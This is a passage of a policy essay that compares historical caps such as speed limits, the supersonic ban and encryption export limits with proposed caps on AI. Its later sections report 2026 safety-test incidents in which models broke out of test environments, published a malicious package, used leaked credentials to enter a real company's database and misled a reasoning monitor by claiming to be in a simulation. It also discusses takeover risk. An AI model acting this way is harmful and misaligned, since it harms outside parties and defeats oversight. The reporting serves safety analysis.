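Full repeal followed in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses. The Senate voted for it by 65 to 35, with 14 Democrats in favour and three Republicans against. President Clinton said he was "deeply disturbed" but signed the bill because it also contained money for roads. Montana, Kansas and several other states had already passed laws that would raise their speed limits as soon as the federal one ended.

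### How many people died because of the repeal?

Most researchers have found that higher speed limits led to more deaths. *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8,739 to 16,352.

*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer 2019), a study for IIHS, compared death rates per mile across states and years, adjusting for unemployment, young drivers and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's highest limit was associated with an 8.5 percent higher death rate on interstates and freeways and a 2.8 percent higher rate on other roads. By this estimate, higher limits caused 36,760 deaths between 1993 and 2017, or 3.8 percent of all road deaths. Farmer's annual figures for 1995 to 2005 add up to about 15,700,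 near the top of the range that Friedman and colleagues give. Nearly two-thirds of the 36,760 deaths were on roads other than interstates and freeways. A state's highest limit usually doesn't apply on those roads, so that part of the estimate is less certain.

The Cato Institute's *Speed Doesn't Kill* argues that repeal did little harm. Safety groups had predicted 6,400 extra deaths, but the national death rate fell to a record low in 1997, and Americans saved about 200 million hours of travel. The prediction looks much too high, since Farmer's estimate for 1997 is about 1,300. But the record low doesn't show that the repeal was harmless, because the death rate on interstates was already falling by about 3 percent a year and might have fallen further under the old limit.

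Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, raised a more serious objection to the usual studies of the 1987 change. Under the 55 mph limit, police spent 29 percent of their patrol hours on rural interstates, which had only 9 percent of the deaths. A higher limit let them spend more time on other work, such as catching drunk drivers, and could also draw fast drivers from country roads onto safer interstates. Lave and Elias therefore compared whole states. Between 1986 and 1988, deaths per mile fell by 6.2 percent in states that had raised the limit and by 2.6 percent in those that hadn't. After a fuller analysis, they concluded that the higher limit had cut statewide death rates by 3.4 to 5.1 percent.

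If people drive many extra miles on safe interstates, however, the statewide death rate per mile falls even if no lives are saved. Lave and Elias's evidence that drivers changed roads is also mixed. In states that raised their limits, traffic grew more slowly on other roads than on interstates, as they expected, but still faster than on similar roads in states that kept the 55 mph limit. Grabowski and Morrisey (2007) found very little sign of this shift in data up to 2002. They found that deaths on rural interstates rose by 36 to 37 percent, with hardly any offsetting fall on other rural roads.

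The argument about police time is harder to dismiss, because a limit that needs a lot of enforcement may lead to deaths elsewhere. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, which responds to Friedman and colleagues, also questions whether interstates are the right priority, noting that 77 percent of deaths in 2008 occurred at 55 mph or less.

van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, set the time saved against the harm. Raising the limit by 10 mph made traffic only 3 to 4 mph faster, but increased fatal accidents by 34 to 60 percent. That is a large effect, though not an implausible one. If traffic had averaged 60 mph before, the exponent of 5.5 that Elvik and colleagues estimated would predict 37 percent more deaths from an extra 3.5 mph.

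Van Benthem estimates that the costs to society of raising the limit, counting pollution as well as crashes, were two to seven times the benefits, and that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph. Many individual drivers still gained from the higher limit, because they kept all the time they saved while other people bore part of the risk and breathed the fumes. This helps explain why a limit that was good for the country was so unpopular with drivers.

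*Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) calculates that the states that adopted a 65 mph speed limit saved time worth $1.54 million for each additional death. US transport officials now put a much higher value on preventing a death, even after adjusting for inflation, so by their standards the time saved was not worth the additional deaths.

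### From a speed limit to a noise limit

In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory. Military test flights in the 1960s had broken windows and angered people in several cities. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that regulators wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. But researchers couldn't say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control one. A limit of Mach 1, the speed of sound, avoided both problems.

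The speed cap also ruled out flights that were fast but quiet. Regulators had anticipated this and let companies apply for special permission to test supersonic aircraft, partly so that someone could show that quiet supersonic flight was possible. The American company Boom Supersonic did so in February 2025, using Mach cutoff, a technique NASA had also studied. The aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound. In the right weather, its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air below and do not reach the ground.

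On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). The order sets a deadline of 6 June 2027 for final noise standards, and the ban stays in force until a new rule replaces it. Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly at any speed if the pressure of its boom at ground level stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 1.94, nearly 18 times as much.

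The new limit is much more closely tied to the harm than a speed limit is, but it still doesn't measure annoyance directly. Aerospace America points out that it sets a maximum pressure instead of a decibel level. *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports criticism from Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation. He says a UN expert group abandoned this measure in 2014 because it reflects annoyance poorly, and he thinks the proposed limit is too lenient.

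The limit could also be too strict for some aircraft. NASA has built the X-59, whose shape is meant to soften the boom to a level people would tolerate. The FAA would still forbid these softer booms over land if their pressure exceeded 0.11. It plans a second rule based on what communities find acceptable, which it would review periodically to keep up with quieter designs. Congress may set a stricter standard first, since the House has passed a bill that would allow no boom to reach the ground. As of July 2026, the Senate had not voted on it.

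### Weak encryption that outlived its cap

In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could export, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. For most of the decade, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion values. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys.

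The 40-bit limit allowed about a trillion possible keys, which was too few to be secure. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days by dividing the search among ordinary computers. The protection also weakened every year, because doubling the speed of computers helps an attacker as much as removing one bit from the key. From the end of 1996 the government allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

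By then software companies were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, who could sell stronger products. Programmers were also challenging the rules in court as a restriction on free speech. The government removed most of the limits in January 2000.

Weak encryption stayed in use long after 2000, when the United States repealed the export limit meant to help its spies. Companies had built it into browsers and servers worldwide, and many Americans used the export versions too because they were easier to download. Server software often still accepted the old keys so that it would work with old browsers. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could force many modern browsers and servers to use export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable to the first such attack, known as FREAK.

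### Two limits that industry stopped

In 1923 Cincinnati voters considered a law that would have required every car in the city to have a governor that limited it to 25 mph. The city already had speed limits of 8 and 15 mph, but most drivers ignored them, and cars were killing about a hundred people a year. Supporters collected 42,000 signatures, according to a reader's summary of Peter Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*.

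Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that the campaign for governors had a budget of $1,392.66, all of it from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies, and bought full-page advertisements. They said the law would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors too. They also pointed out that a driver could defeat a governor by coasting downhill in neutral.

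The law lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. If the figure for signatures is right, most people who signed the petition didn't vote for the law. The advertisements may have changed their minds, and signing a petition is also easier than agreeing to buy a governor. Car deaths in the city rose from 103 in 1923 to 157 in 1929, but the number of cars was growing too, so the rise is weak evidence of what governors would have done.

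The vote alarmed the car industry even though the industry won. Norton reports in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions". His solution was to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. The industry spent much of the decade doing so, and car makers didn't face another serious attempt to require governors for a long time.

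The American plan to require speed limiters on trucks divided the industry. The American Trucking Associations, which represents the large companies, had asked for a limiter rule in 2006. Many of its members already used limiters to save fuel, so a mandate would have cost them little and slowed their smaller competitors. OOIDA, which represents those competitors, fought the rule for years.

In 2016 US regulators proposed requiring speed limiters on heavy vehicles but did not choose a speed. They estimated that a limit of 60 mph would save 162 to 498 lives a year, and a limit of 68 mph would save 27 to 96. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a package of measures for truck drivers, citing safety concerns and gaps in the data. The data does have gaps, but Ontario's experience suggests that the rule would have done some good.

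### Who gets a cap repealed

Drivers felt the 55 mph limit on every long trip, and western senators heard about it from their voters. The few thousand people it saved each year couldn't lobby for it because they didn't know it had saved them. Insurers and safety groups defended the limit on their behalf, with good evidence, but lost. The same imbalance makes it easier to block a proposed cap than to repeal an existing one. Car owners and dealers in Cincinnati knew what they would lose from speed governors, but nobody could tell which children the devices would save.

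Chisholm argues that governments overlook people who would have benefited from a technology that a rule delays. The record on roads suggests that governments can also take these people into account once a technology has millions of users. His point is stronger before then. Hardly anyone in Britain owned a car in 1895, and supersonic passengers have had almost no lobby, which may be one reason the American ban has lasted more than fifty years.

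Foreign competition did more to end the encryption limits, as it had with the red flag laws. Some caps end for reasons unrelated to their effects. France, for example, gave up its motorcycle limit because the EU wanted common rules.

Widespread disobedience helped end both the 20 mph and 55 mph limits, but it isn't good evidence that a limit is useless. The 55 mph limit saved lives even though many drivers broke it, because they drove at 60 or 65 instead of 70 or 75.

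### What review dates can fix

Expiry dates have a poor record of ending caps that have outlived their purpose. The 1865 Act, the 1903 Act, the 55 mph limit and Britain's 70 mph trial were all meant to be temporary, and all lasted many years longer than planned. Parliament could renew the 1903 Act in a batch of other laws without discussing speed. An expiry date works better if legislators have to vote on the cap separately, and if somebody has collected the evidence in time. Henry Bruce had no accident figures to give the Commons in 1873. Congress had a thorough review of the 55 mph limit in 1984, but still loosened the limit three years later.

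A cap that rises on a schedule suits changes that are easy to predict. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a limit on the length of encryption keys must rise by two bits every three years to keep messages equally hard to break. Such a schedule would have kept the encryption allowed under the 40-bit limit from getting weaker over time, but it was already too weak when the limit was set.

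Raising a cap based on evidence, as in OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits, requires a measure of safety that people trust. American regulators had no such measure for sonic booms in 1973, but they allowed test flights, which gave companies a way to show that the ban had become unnecessary. British car makers had no similar exemption before 1896, so they couldn't legally demonstrate on a public road that a light car was safe at 10 mph.

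A review should also be able to tighten a limit or bring one back. After Britain abolished its speed limit for cars, Parliament needed a new Act to restore one in towns, and the country went without one for just over four years. In the last full year without a limit, more people died on Britain's roads than in 1930, the year before abolition, when deaths were already high.

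## Does the record of vehicles carry over to AI?

Britain abolished its speed limit for cars and brought a limit back just over four years later, after deaths rose. It could risk the experiment because even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people and leaves everyone else able to change the law. Supporters of caps on AI fear a mistake that would leave nobody able to correct it.

Both sides cite the history of vehicles selectively. Opponents of caps cite the red flag laws and seldom mention truck limiters, which seem to have prevented some serious crashes. Supporters could point to the 55 mph limit, which saved lives. But Congress could judge that limit by years of accident figures, and nobody has similar data for superintelligence. AI differs from vehicles in several other ways, and the differences don't all favour one side.

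### How bad can it get?

Road crashes are so common that Elvik and colleagues could fit their formulas to data from 13 countries. Ontario's researchers could likewise count speeding truck drivers before and after a cap. Researchers couldn't make such a comparison for AI takeovers, because an AI that took control from people permanently would do so only once. Supporters therefore can't show that a cap would work. The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence for opponents, because there would be no disasters before the first one even if the risk were high.

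People can recover from most AI failures. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a refund, and the attack on Hugging Face did little damage. Even after the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, people could rebuild and pass new laws. The record of vehicles is a reasonable guide to failures of this kind but a poor guide to permanent ones, which are the main reason anyone proposes a strict cap.

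### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows how much depends on the worst case. Suppose a cap delays benefits worth B a year by T years, and a disaster would cost L. The cap is worth having if

(cut in the chance of disaster) × L > B × T

or, put another way, if it cuts the chance by more than BT/L. If the disaster would cost as much as 1,000 years of benefits, a one-year delay has to cut its chance by more than 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The table gives the break-even cut for other values. A delay of four months is roughly what Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

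| Cost of the disaster, in years of benefits | 4-month delay | 1-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 100 points | never pays |
| 33 | 1 point | 3 points | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 0.03 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 points | 0.0001 points | 0.001 points |

The disaster in the first row could be one people recover from. If a hijacked internet cost $500 billion and delaying AI cost $500 billion a year, a one-year delay would break even only if it prevented a disaster that was otherwise certain. The argument for a long delay therefore depends almost entirely on permanent losses.

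People disagree about every input, including the yearly benefit, B. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect clinical trials and slow-moving organisations to delay the benefits. This disagreement doesn't affect the break-even point if the disaster consists of losing those same benefits forever, because a larger B then raises the loss, L, in proportion.

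The number of years matters much more. Someone who discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year would value an endless stream of them at about 33 years' worth, and would want a one-year delay to cut the risk by 3 percentage points. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people today would use a far larger number of years. Extinction would also destroy everything else that people value, which raises L on any view. Bostrom's model, which counts only people already alive, requires a cut of about 1.9 points for each year of delay if the risk is 20 percent.

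The hardest input to estimate is how much a delay would cut the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If the risk is 10 percent and a year's delay removes a hundredth of it, the cut is 0.1 percentage points, which breaks even in the 1,000-year row. If the risk is 1 in 2,000, even a delay that removed all of it would not break even in that row. Hubinger's figure is one well-informed person's opinion, and it doesn't estimate how much of the risk a delay would remove.

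In the bottom row of the table, a million years are at stake, so a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by only one in a million to be worthwhile. Nobody can estimate a change that small, so supporters could use the calculation to justify almost any delay, which should make them uneasy. The calculation helps show where two people disagree, but it can't settle which of them is right.

### A skill that helps both sides

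A truck going faster always carries more energy into a crash, which is why the power model of speed and crashes works as well as it does. AI ability is more like a motorcycle's engine power, because the harm depends on how people use it. Software that finds security flaws can help an attacker break in or help the owner fix the flaws first. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

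This weakens the case for a cap, especially one that some people can evade. A cap that everyone obeys holds attackers and defenders to the same level, but if only defenders obey it, attackers gain an advantage, as getaway drivers would if only police cars had speed limiters.

A truck's energy at 105 km/h also stays the same however well its maker designs it, but developers can train a model to behave better. Anthropic tested several of its models in a simulated exercise that offered no honest way to succeed. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

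Thirty percent is still a lot. A more capable model with the same rate of bad behaviour would also do more damage, since it could get into better-defended systems. And a motorcycle's rider chooses the route, while an AI agent makes many of its own decisions about how to do a job. Capability is less tightly linked to harm in AI than speed is on the road, but nobody can rely on a careful user to keep a capable model from doing harm.

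### Would a cap have stopped the 2026 break-ins?

Models from more than one company got into real outside systems during safety tests in 2026. These incidents are the closest thing AI has to first accident reports, and both sides cite them.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to the company's own technical account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, and that its agents also got into other companies' environments.

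Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in capture-the-flag exercises from a single outside partner, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 got online and tried to set up an email account. It couldn't find a way to buy the phone number this required, so it switched to a free disposable email service. It used the new address to open an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

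The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Stopping was partly luck, since the model usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

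In July Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

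Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI describes a similar misconfiguration at Irregular, one of its testing partners. Isolating a test network properly is much cheaper than slowing an industry.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is harder to explain as a setup mistake, because its staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as they usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Isolation would have prevented this too, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard. But customers want agents that can use the internet, so isolation can't protect people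 from a model once it is on sale.

After release, safety depends on how the model behaves and on software that monitors it. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would reliably catch such behaviour. Another set, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulated environment.

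Most of the proposed caps would not have prevented these incidents. A limit on releasing models doesn't cover tests done before release, and the waiting periods under discussion would allow safety testing to continue. The very low training limit in the MIRI agreement would probably have prevented them, because nobody could have trained the models involved. But one of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a cap that prevented all of them would have had to hold AI at roughly its 2025 level.

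Moving limits might even make such accidents more likely. Before a lab can go on to the next level, testers have to find out how dangerous its model is, and they usually switch off the safeguards to do that. Governments that want a moving limit should therefore require secure test environments first.

Supporters of slower progress can still draw on the incidents. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the January incident. The company found the incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A company that learns in August what its model did in January has trouble keeping up with its own technology, and more time would help. Anthropic gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown.

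### Building a model and driving a car

The red flag laws applied only on public roads. An engineer could legally build a fast steam carriage and drive it at full speed on a private estate, and Butler's engines were used in boats. A cap on AI training would apply to private work too, so in this respect it would restrict research more than the 1865 Act did.

The difference also shows why a cap on use alone might fail. A fast car in a locked shed harms nobody, but a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the attack. A stolen traction engine also can't be copied, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they have storage for.

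Limits on building AI models should also be easier to enforce than speed limits on drivers. The police had to catch speeding drivers one at a time, but only a few companies train the leading models, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Truck speed limiters are the nearest parallel, since the law regulates the machine rather than each driver's behaviour, and Ontario's limiters slowed trucks fairly well. But no inspector can read a model's ability the way an officer can read a limiter's setting, which takes only minutes.

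### Twice as fast

The petrol car made the 1865 Act look absurd about twenty years after it passed. Lawmakers have much less time with AI. Four years ago, as Amodei points out, models could hardly write a coherent line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the biggest AI companies.

Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the study. They examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about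 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though they thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the strongest part of its case.

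Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of METR's staff hadn't expected so much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

A doubling means AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but didn't take part in the study.

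1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to supply half, and compute still grows at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of four to nine times.
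3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more work. Cotra therefore guesses that the boost to labour today is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity boost of about twelvefold. This agrees with Cotra's guess, but her guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may be speeding up open-ended research much less.

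Cotra's second step also helps explain why Larsen and Dean want to cap the computing power that labs use for capability research. In their example, a 15 percent cap leaves that research with less than a quarter of its previous compute. If labour stayed the same, the rate of discovery would fall by slightly more than half. Labour would also fall, because the AIs doing the research run on the same chips.

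If the pace of AI progress doubled, a bill that takes two years to pass would take effect after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. Even a company's own rules can lag. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy from that month also sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. About four months later, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

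This is a problem for any law that sets a fixed numerical limit. Parliament could leave the 1865 Act alone for years without much harm because road vehicles barely changed. It also weakens the usual advice to wait for evidence, since AI might pass through several generations while a committee collected it. A legislature that wants a cap would do better to let an expert agency adjust the limit quickly, with a court or a vote to check the agency. If the true acceleration is only 1.1 times, lawmakers have a little more time, but AI was already advancing much faster than they could act.

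### Can one country act alone?

Britain's speed limits protected people on British roads even if France built faster cars, though British manufacturers might lose sales. A country that caps AI on its own gets only part of the safety benefit, because an AI built elsewhere could escape across the internet or give a hostile government a military advantage. The argument over China is therefore about safety as well as trade.

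US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead, and wants them to protect their large advantage in computing power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as disastrous as people assume. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This last point is the most damaging to Bessent's position,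 because the United States would gain little from winning a race to build AI it couldn't control.

The case for acting alone first is that somebody has to start, and a country is more believable once it has slowed down itself. Lifland's pause and Amodei's slowdown would both begin in the United States, though the two men also want talks with China. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit either country's AI, but it could give the two governments some practice in sharing information.

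Others, including Scher and colleagues, think only an agreement can work. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies can't contain them. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, borrowing from arms control, and would give a body with wider legitimacy the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This is a sensible answer to the question of who should decide. But arms control treaties have often taken years to negotiate and, judging by METR's estimate, there may not be that much time.

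A break-even calculation helps separate these positions. Suppose an American slowdown cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point if the United States stays ahead, but the chance would be 20 points higher if a less careful rival took the lead. The slowdown then raises the total risk if there is more than a 5 percent chance that it makes the United States lose its lead (0.05 × 20 = 1). These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks Chinese labs would be just as careful as American ones would put the extra risk at zero.

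The answer depends heavily on the length of the slowdown. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of it. A ten-year ceiling would use up all of it unless China accepted one too.
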